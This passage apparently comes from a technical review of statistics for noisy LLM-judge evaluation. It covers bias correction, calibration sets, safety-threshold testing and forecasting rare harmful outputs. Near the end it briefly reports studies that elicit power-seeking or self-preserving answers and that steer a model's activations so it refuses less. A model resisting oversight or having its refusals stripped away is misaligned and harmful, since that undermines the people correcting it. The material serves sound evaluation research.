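Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for right-or-wrong grades, no standard method has a lower variance than the tuned one in large samples. The w = 1 version has the next lowest variance, and Rogan-Gladen has the highest unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

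They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a tenth of them as labels. The 90% intervals had these widths for the win rate:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | 35 to 44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 27 to 30 |

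An interval 76 points wide is almost useless. Even the tuned method doesn't seem to have gained anything from the judges here, since the ordinary formula gives widths of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone. The judges' estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. A judge at the top of that range can reduce the variance by about a fifth, but with so few labels, the extra error in estimating the weight and the variance can cancel a gain of that size.

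### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

With unlimited judged replies and the best weight, the variance of prediction-powered inference is:

θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²) / m

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human grade, and ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]. With an unlimited number of judged replies, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ², which is 37.5% for the retailer's judge. With 500 judged replies, the reduction is 27%.

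Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting its verdicts can save at most about half the ground-truth labels.

A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 replies right, and the judge is also right 90% of the time, so the judge makes 100 mistakes. These mistakes do the least harm if the judge rejects 100 correct replies and never accepts a wrong one. All 800 accepted replies are then correct, and people learn nothing by checking them. But the judge also rejects 200 replies, 100 wrong and 100 correct, so half of its rejections are mistakes.

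All the remaining uncertainty is in those rejected replies. They make up a share 2(1 − θ) of the total, and each has a variance of 1/4, so the variance left over is (1 − θ)/2. Dividing by the original variance, θ(1 − θ), gives 1/(2θ), which can't be less than one half. The largest possible saving is therefore:

1 − 1/(2θ)

This is 44% for an assistant that is right 90% of the time and 37.5% for one that is right 80% of the time. The argument assumes right-or-wrong grades, randomly chosen labels and a judge that is more likely to accept a correct reply than a wrong one. (A judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative once someone reversed its verdicts.)

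The retailer's judge grades 80% of the replies correctly when the assistant's accuracy is 50%, so the limit doesn't apply there. If the assistant improved to 90%, the same judge would grade 88% correctly, making it less accurate than the assistant, and its saving would drop from 37.5% to 24%. The judge's error rates would be the same, but there would be fewer wrong replies to find and its false alarms would matter more.

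The same quantity explains the 85% threshold. The Rogan-Gladen correction alone beats human grades only when ρ² exceeds one half, which is impossible for a judge subject to the limit. Evaluators who test a new model with an older, weaker judge should therefore expect to need more than half as many human labels as they would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice than the limit allows.

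The limit concerns the judge's accuracy at grading, which can be much higher than its accuracy at answering. A weak model with the shop's return policy in its prompt may grade replies better than a strong assistant writes them. Reference answers can therefore reduce both the bias of the raw score and the number of human labels needed to correct it.

### Which replies people should grade

All these calculations depend on how the evaluator chose the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of the replies under test, or at least to resemble one. The Rogan-Gladen correction has a different requirement: the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets, but the share of correct replies may differ. The table shows what each method would estimate on average for the retailer's assistant, whose true accuracy is 50%, if the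 staff labelled 200 replies in different ways:

| Source of the 200 labels | Human grades alone | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the assistant's replies | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Old batch with 75% correct replies, same judge error rates | 75.0% | 68.6% | 50.0% |
| Another assistant, also 50% correct, judge's specificity 0.8 instead of 0.7 | 50.0% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
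| 100 replies the judge accepted and 100 it rejected | 43.8% | 48.2% | 59.5% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction when the human labels come from an old batch. Evaluators reuse old labels because new ones are expensive, but the model's accuracy may have changed since the labels were collected. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, only this correction stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the labeled batch and the set being scored. Chen and colleagues derive their efficiency results for a random sample and leave such shifts to future work, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

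Still, the judge's error rates may well change when accuracy does. If accuracy fell because customers started asking harder questions, those questions will probably be harder to judge too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much using error rates from other data can change an estimate. It used two judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures for testing image recognition. Correcting the judges' counts with error rates from four other image sets gave estimates from 42% to 87%. Using error rates measured against human labels for ImageNet-Hard itself gave 48%.

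Sometimes an evaluator can see what affects the judge. If the judge is more lenient towards long replies, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for short and long replies, correcting each group's score and then combining the scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, and one version lets these rates differ between groups of outputs. Each group needs its own human labels, so correcting by group works only for a few groups.

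The last row of the table shows an easy mistake, which is to label equal numbers of accepted and rejected replies. The judge accepts 60% of all replies, so this sample contains too many rejected ones. The estimated sensitivity is then 0.86 instead of 0.9 and the estimated specificity is 0.78 instead of 0.7, which leaves the corrected score close to 60%. The evaluator can fix this by weighting each group by its share of all replies. People would find about 75% of the accepted replies and 12.5% of the rejected ones correct, which gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%.

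Lee and colleagues suggest a different imbalance, based on the true grade. The variance formula multiplies the error in specificity by (1 − θ)² and the error in sensitivity by θ², so a high-scoring system needs more correct answers in the calibration set. For a fairly accurate judge, they recommend approximately:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p̂ − 1) × √[ (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) ]

A small pilot, with perhaps ten answers of each kind, gives first estimates of q₀ and q₁. For the retailer's assistant, which is 50% accurate, the rule suggests 107 wrong and 93 correct replies, close to an equal split. For an assistant that is 90% accurate, it suggests 50 wrong and 150 correct replies, which reduces the calibration part of the variance by about 30% compared with an equal split.

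The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows which replies are correct until a person has graded them. It is most useful when the evaluator already has human-graded answers and pays mainly to run the judge on them, or can write wrong answers deliberately. However, deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. Once someone has chosen the mixture of correct and wrong answers by hand, the share of correct answers in the set doesn't measure the system's accuracy, so prediction-powered inference no longer works without reweighting.

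### Scores on a scale

Some judges give marks instead of accepting or rejecting. The Rogan-Gladen correction extends to k marks by replacing q₀ and q₁ with a k × k table of how often the judge gives each mark to answers that deserve a given mark. Inverting the table recovers the true distribution. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that reviews papers on a six-point scale and avoids extreme marks. Out of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave this mark to 312 on average, and the correction reduced that to about 265.

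The table has many more entries to estimate than a pair of error rates, and rare marks may have only a few human labels. If the evaluator only needs the average score, prediction-powered inference doesn't require the table. Chen and colleagues found that estimating the average human score separately for each mark the judge gives was most precise, because the relationship between the judge's marks and human scores need not be a straight line. For example, the average human score for answers the judge marks 3 might be much higher than the midpoint between the averages for those it marks 2 and 4.

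### Correcting without human labels

Comparing several judges' grades can in principle reveal their error rates without any human grades, as in the Dawid-Skene method. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) builds on this idea to correct scores and compute confidence intervals. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that judges' mistakes are independent across all items with the same true grade. The new method assumes this only among those that also have similar observed features, such as grading difficulty, which it infers from a numerical summary of the text. In simulations based on real political-science data, it had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

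This assumption is weaker but still hard for language-model judges to meet, because they often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel did. If judges share a misconception that isn't visible in the text's features, the method will count their agreement as accuracy. The paper treats the method as a complement to human validation, and a modest random sample of human grades would be a sensible check on its results.

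### Comparing two systems with one calibration set

Sharing a calibration set between systems saves labels, but it requires the judge to have the same error rates on both. Take the earlier example of assistants A and B, which are equally accurate but get raw scores of 60% and 55% because the judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. If the staff grade only A's replies, the correction gives the right answer for A, but for B it gives:

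(0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 41.7%

A's false lead has grown from 5 points to 8.3. This is no accident. When both corrections use the same error rates, the specificity cancels in the difference:

estimated gap = (p̂_A − p̂_B) / J

A shared correction therefore only enlarges the raw gap, so if the raw gap has the wrong sign, the corrected gap does too.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler found a case like this in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two larger models judged whether the written reasoning led to the correct answer. The judges didn't see the final answer, and the answer key supplied the true grades. On the biology questions used for testing, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. These were the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

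| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, labels from each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The wrong model already had the higher raw score, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted most of the wrong answers from both. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it was close to guessing on Gemma's answers. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

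Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval just missed the true 4.8 points. Doubling the labels didn't help, giving an estimate of 14.2 points with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5. With such a poor judge, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels, and all the biology results use the same random split of the questions. An unlucky split could therefore explain much of the error, so this case is stronger evidence against shared calibration than against prediction-powered inference.

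Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, ΔJ, all with confidence intervals. In biology, the interval for ΔJ was −0.46 to −0.13, which excludes zero and is a clear sign that the systems shouldn't share a correction. But a shared correction can mislead even when the interval includes zero. On the maths questions, where the two models were nearly tied, the interval for ΔJ with Mistral Large was −0.25 to 0.02. The shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6 points, when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

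Measuring ΔJ also takes many labels. The true ΔJ between assistants A and B is −0.1, but with 100 correct and 100 wrong replies from each, the 95% margin would be about 0.15, so the retailer could easily miss the difference that creates A's false lead. Once it has paid for 200 labels from each assistant, it might as well use them to correct each assistant's score separately.

A judge can get a comparison right by luck. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The two errors of about 39 points almost cancelled, so the raw gap was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. The gap alone would have made the judge look very accurate.

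## Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a failure rate is low enough. Suppose the retailer will put its assistant online only if fewer than 5% of the assistant's replies promise a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. An estimate of 4% wouldn't show that the rate is below 5%, because the true rate might be 6%.

Here the property being counted is failure, so q₁ is now the judge's sensitivity to failures. The true failure rate is θ, the limit is L and the judge's false-positive rate is f.

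### Starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and gives it up only if the results would be improbable under it. Here the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, meaning that θ is at or above L. The evaluator can then make two kinds of error:

- Approving an unsafe system. The evaluator chooses a cap on this probability, usually 5%.
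- Rejecting a safe system. This becomes less likely with a larger test, or with a system further below the limit.

If evaluators assumed that an assistant's failure rate was below the limit until a test showed otherwise, an assistant above the limit would be more likely to pass a small test than a large one. For example, an assistant that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of giving 20 acceptable replies in a row, which would give the evaluators no reason to reject it.

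### What zero failures prove

Assume for now that the grading is perfect. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − θ)^n. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, lists how many trials without a failure are needed for common limits: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The retailer needs 59 for its 5% limit.

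The evaluator should set the limit before seeing the results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked whether an evaluation method reports signals where none exist, and found no false signals in 20 components. The upper bound on the rate of false signals was 13.9%, which met the 20% limit set in advance but would not have met a 10% limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model has no failures on the set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, which meets a limit of 1% but not one of 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time.

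Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many safe systems. An evaluator can allow a few failures in exchange for a larger test, using the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. All three designs below approve a system at the 5% limit no more than 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Replies needed | Chance of approval if θ is 2% | Chance of approval if θ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
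| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% | 98% |

A test can support a lower failure rate even if it finds a failure. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. At 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 requests, so seeing only one is evidence for the 0.5% rate.

*CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying AI systems trained by trial and error, notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests extending the test only when early results look promising. That saves trials, but each extra check gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. Suppose the retailer passes an assistant that has no failures in 59 replies, and otherwise extends the test to 93 replies, allowing one failure, and then to 124, allowing two. An assistant with a failure rate at the 5% limit would pass at one of these points about 9% of the time, so a test with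 several checks needs a stricter bound at each.

The cap on false approvals doesn't determine what share of approved systems are unsafe. If a company tests 80 assistants that fail 5% of the time and 20 that fail 2% of the time, the 59-reply test will approve about four of the unsafe ones and six of the safe ones.

### A grader that misses failures

Now suppose the judge misses some failures but never flags an acceptable reply. It flags each reply with probability θ × q₁, so the zero-failure rule applies to that product. Dividing by the sensitivity gives a bound on θ:

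upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × q₁)

With 300 replies and no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% for a perfect grader, 1.1% for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9, and 2% for one with a sensitivity of 0.5.

The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain. If it caught 9 of 10 known failures, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 56% to almost 100%. If we split the 5% error allowance equally between this uncertainty and the sampling error in the 300 clean replies, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 2.2%.

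A judge with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 15 of 300 replies even if all of them are acceptable, so the retailer would almost never see a test with no flagged replies.

### A test that allows for both kinds of judge error

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses a noisy judge and corrects the limit instead of the score. Suppose the retailer's judge grades 10,000 replies. The staff measure its error rates on 200 human-graded replies from an earlier version of the assistant, 10 of which are failures. The judge flags 9 of those 10 and about 5% of the other 190, so q₁ is 0.9 and f is 0.05.

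The first step converts the limit into the share of replies that the judge would flag if the assistant were exactly at the limit:

L′ = f + (q₁ − f) × L = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25%

An observed rate just below 9.25% isn't enough, because the judged sample and both error rates contain noise. With m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable replies among the human labels, the second step adds up the variances:

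variance = L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/m₀

= 0.0000084 + 0.0000225 + 0.0002256 = 0.0002565

The standard error is therefore 1.6 points. The test is one-sided, since only a low rate leads to approval, so the margin is 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96:

threshold = 9.25% − 1.645 × 1.6% ≈ 6.6%

Finally, the retailer compares the judged rate with this threshold and approves the assistant only if the rate is lower. A perfect assistant would have a judged rate of 5% because of false positives. An assistant has an even chance of approval if its average judged rate is 6.6%, which means a true failure rate of (6.6% − 5%) / 0.85, or about 1.9%. An assistant with a true rate of 3% is well within the limit but would usually fail the test.

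### Where the power goes

The false-positive rate accounts for 88% of the variance, because almost all replies are acceptable and a small error in f affects every one of them. The table shows how the result would change under different conditions:

| Evidence | Judged rate must be below | True rate with an even chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 judged replies instead of 10,000 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
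| 1,000 human labels, including 50 failures | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| False-positive rate of 1% instead of 5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 200 new human labels, no judge | not used | 2.5% |
| 200 new human labels and the judge, tuned prediction-powered inference | not used | 3.0% |

Having the judge grade ten times as many replies barely helps. The retailer would do better to ignore the judge and have its staff grade 200 replies from the new assistant. (The 2.5% uses the same normal approximation as the other rows. An exact test would allow at most four failures and give 2.3%.) Prediction-powered inference does better still because Feng and colleagues' test, like the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses the human labels only to measure the judge.

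Feng and colleagues derived the condition under which the judge adds power, assuming large samples and human labels drawn at random from the system under test:

(q₁ − f)² > [ L² × q₁(1 − q₁)/θ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

For the retailer's judge and a true failure rate of 2%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 2.8. At the same sensitivity, the judge would help only if its false-positive rate were below about 0.5%. With only 200 labels, a false-positive rate below roughly 2% would be enough.

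They also ran experiments in which they knew the true failure rate. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from a judge, the test kept false approvals to about 5%, even when the judge was very poor. When the judge had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test rejected far fewer safe systems than a test that used only the human labels. It had no such advantage when the false-positive rate was 50%.

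The pattern was similar on real data. Small language models classified comments as toxic or hateful, and larger ones judged the classifications. In another experiment, judges assessed whether replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, were safe. With good judges, the test was more powerful than one using human labels alone, but prediction-powered inference usually did better. No practical method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this shortfall the "oracle gap". In the retailer's case, it is the difference between 1.9% and 4.4%.

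Most of this evidence comes from systems that fail often, including a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time. False positives matter much more when failures are rare, so a judge that helps at a limit of 25% may be useless at 1%.

### When the calibration set is too small

The guarantee is weaker than the 5% cap suggests because it relies on the normal approximation. Feng and colleagues' theorem adds error terms that shrink only with the square roots of the sample sizes, including the number of human-labelled failures. With only 10 such failures, the approximation is poor for the sensitivity. Feng and colleagues suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds for rare failures and very small calibration sets.

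In one of their examples, an unlucky calibration set led to a false approval. The classifier was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. Among the 25 human-labelled comments in the calibration set, the judge flagged all 8 mistakes but also 9 of the 17 correct classifications, which gave an estimated false-positive rate of 53%. That raised the converted limit to 67%, and the classifier passed because its judged rate was 45%.

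The evaluator had reason to doubt these numbers. If the judge really flagged 53% of correct classifications, even a perfect classifier would have had a judged rate of 53%. A judged rate well below the estimated false-positive rate means the estimate is probably too high, or the judge behaves differently on the two sets of outputs. Either way, the evaluator should collect more labels before approving a system.

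### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

If an evaluator has good reason to believe that the judge's error rates lie within certain ranges, the simplest way to use those ranges is to assume the worst case. Suppose the retailer is sure that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.8 and its false-positive rate is at least 4%. An assistant at the 5% limit would then have a judged rate of at least 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 7.8%. Allowing for noise in 10,000 judged replies lowers the approval threshold to about 7.4%. If the judge's true sensitivity is still 0.9 and its true false-positive rate is still 5%, an assistant with a true failure rate of 2.8% has an even chance of approval.

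The retailer needs a lower bound on the false positive rate because, if it assumed too many false alarms, it would dismiss real failures as false alarms. Without such a bound, the threshold would be below 4%, and even a perfect assistant would fail the test, since its judged rate is 5%. But showing that the false positive rate is at least 4% when it is really 5% takes about 1,300 human-labelled acceptable replies, so the bound is easy to get only if the evidence for it already exists.

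Feng and colleagues also tried limiting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. The test then rejected safe systems less often, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. Their tightest ranges were centred on the judge's true error rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. If the true rates lie outside the range, the test may approve too many unsafe systems.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes the ranges from the human labels. It calculates a 75% Bayesian interval for each error rate, then finds the failure rate and error rates within those intervals that best fit all the data. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other estimators, or up to about 30% when the method grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. However, the method produces an estimate rather than a test, so it doesn't limit how often false approvals occur.

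Its analysis also shows that the range for the false-positive rate matters more than the range for the sensitivity when failures are rare. If the evaluator fixes both rates at slightly wrong values, a mistake in the false-positive rate causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity, where θ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 5%, that is 19 times as much.

### When failures are rare, most flags are false

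Now suppose the retailer is worried about something more serious, such as the assistant revealing another customer's address. The limit is 1 in 1,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of only 1%. If the assistant is exactly at the limit, 100,000 replies will on average look like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
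| Acceptable replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are real, or about 8%. The ratio of real to false flags is:

(θ × q₁) / [ (1 − θ) × f ]

For rare failures, reducing false positives therefore helps far more than catching a few more failures. *HALLMARK* (2026) found this with language models that look for fabricated references in papers. If 2% of references were fabricated, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini caught fewer fabrications but raised far fewer false positives.

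*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that try to predict unethical actions before an AI model carries them out. It assumes that 8% of cases are unethical, and counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of those cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that misses exactly 25% needs a false-positive rate below about 2.8% for 70% of its flags to be correct.

Correcting for false positives doesn't work well at such low failure rates. The retailer's judge would flag 1.00% of a perfect assistant's replies and 1.09% of the replies of an assistant at the limit. People would have to grade about 34,000 acceptable replies to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough for a perfect assistant to have even a 50% chance of passing Feng and colleagues' test. If they graded the assistant's replies directly, 2,995 replies would be enough, and a perfect assistant would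 always pass.

### Having people review the flags

A better use of the judge is *two-stage review*, where the judge screens all the replies and people check only those it flags. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false positives, so the zero-failure rule for a grader that misses failures applies again. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,330 replies with no confirmed failure. People would review only the 33 or so acceptable replies that the judge flags, instead of 2,995.

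Reviewing flags can also show that a judge is better than it looked. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied judges of answers based on source documents. It planted a false claim for the answering model to pick up. When a judge flagged an answer that had avoided this claim, the automatic labels counted the flag as a false positive. People reviewed 25 of these flags and found that none were actually false positives. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different error.

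Two-stage review cannot find failures that the judge never flagged. In the table above, people would confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity gives the correct total of 100, but only if the sensitivity really is 0.9, and it doesn't identify the ten failures the judge missed.

The confirmed flags also can't be used to measure the sensitivity. People have to look for failures among the unflagged replies, where only about 1 in 9,900 is a failure. If they checked 300 of these replies and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged replies would be about 1%. That would allow for almost 1,000 missed failures and a total failure rate of 1.1%, which is 11 times the limit. The saving in human labels therefore depends on having measured the sensitivity elsewhere, for example on failures from earlier versions or on planted failures, which may be easier to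 catch.

A second judge can catch some failures that the first misses, but judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose the first judge misses 10% of failures and the second misses 20%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 2%. *R-BED* uses bounds that don't assume independence, and under these the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Without evidence about how the judges' misses overlap, the retailer should still use a sensitivity of 0.9. If the human reviewers also wrongly clear 10% of the real failures they are shown, the combined sensitivity falls to 0.81, and the retailer needs about 3,700 replies instead of 3,330.

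## Estimating rare behaviour and what queries cannot reveal

If about 3,000 replies reveal no other customer's address, the retailer can be 95% confident that its assistant reveals one less than once in 1,000 replies. But if the assistant answers a million questions a year, it could still reveal up to 1,000 addresses in that time.

If a behaviour occurs in a share θ of replies, N replies will contain θ × N cases on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies:

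| Replies | Average number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (a test) | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a behaviour that an ordinary test would almost certainly miss could still occur thousands of times a day. To estimate how often it occurs, an evaluator has to either learn more from each query than whether the reply was a failure, or make failures more frequent in the test and then correct the estimate for that increase.

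### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Two queries can both get a harmless reply even though one would produce a harmful reply once in a billion attempts and the other once in a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour.

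If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

A few queries can account for most of this risk. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10 million, and the other ten each have a probability of 1%. The ten risky queries have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one case, and all the others together have a 0.1% chance. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how high the largest probabilities will be.

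Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, allows three general shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, which gives:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

To find C and k, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Under the formula, this score rises linearly with ln n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

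Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, and under the formula it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The last column shows the forecast if the second measurement had come out about three times lower:

| One query in | Elicitation probability | With a lower second measurement |
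|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Both forecasts predict queries far riskier than any in the test. But a threefold change in one measurement changes the forecast for a million queries fivefold. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, though Jones and colleagues still found it sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

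### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 2 percentage points, so most of these misses were between one tiny probability and another. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of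 the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and underestimates are the more serious mistake for safety.

The Gumbel method was better than the simpler method at forecasting what share of requests would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, even when no request in the test exceeded it. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six to seven on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of thousands.

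In most of these experiments, the behaviour was writing one particular harmful sentence or a key word in it. Jones and colleagues could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, which requires grey-box access. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted how many contained the key word. This requires only query access, but at least a million replies. The forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

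They also tested whether instructions such as "act as a health assistant" could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast matters most.

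The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, but real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling is expensive when a query's elicitation probability is tiny. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing replies from a second model that shows the behaviour more often, then giving each reply a weight to correct for the switch. Write p(y) for the probability that the tested model writes reply y, and q(y) for the probability that the second model does. With n replies from the second model:

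estimated probability = (1/n) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose the tested model has only one possible harmful reply to a query and writes it once in 10,000 attempts. The reply would probably not appear in 500 ordinary attempts. If the second model writes it half the time, 500 attempts produce about 250 harmful replies, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 4.5% of that value, and ordinary sampling would need 5 million replies to be as precise.

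The method works much less well if the second model rarely writes some of the harmful replies. Suppose there are two harmful replies, which the tested model writes with probabilities of 0.006% and 0.004%. The second model writes the first one half the time but the other only once in 10,000 attempts. In about 95% of studies with 500 replies, the other one will never appear, and the estimate will be about 0.006% instead of 0.01%. In most of the rest, it appears once with a large weight of 0.4, which raises the estimate to about 0.09%. These occasional high estimates keep the average across studies correct, even though most studies give an estimate that is too low.

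### Using an unsafe copy of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates the second model by adding a fixed pattern to the tested model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the two models similar, the method can blend their token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first part of the reply. The method requires the tested model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model.

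They tested it with 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Estimates from 1,000 replies by the unsafe copy generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. In tests of flattery and made-up facts, the method also needed far fewer samples than ordinary sampling for two of the models. Overall, it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. This is a much smaller reduction than in the ideal example above, because a real model can write a harmful reply in many ways.

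The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. If 10 of 10,000 ordinary replies are harmful, the exact 95% interval for the probability runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts, yet some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

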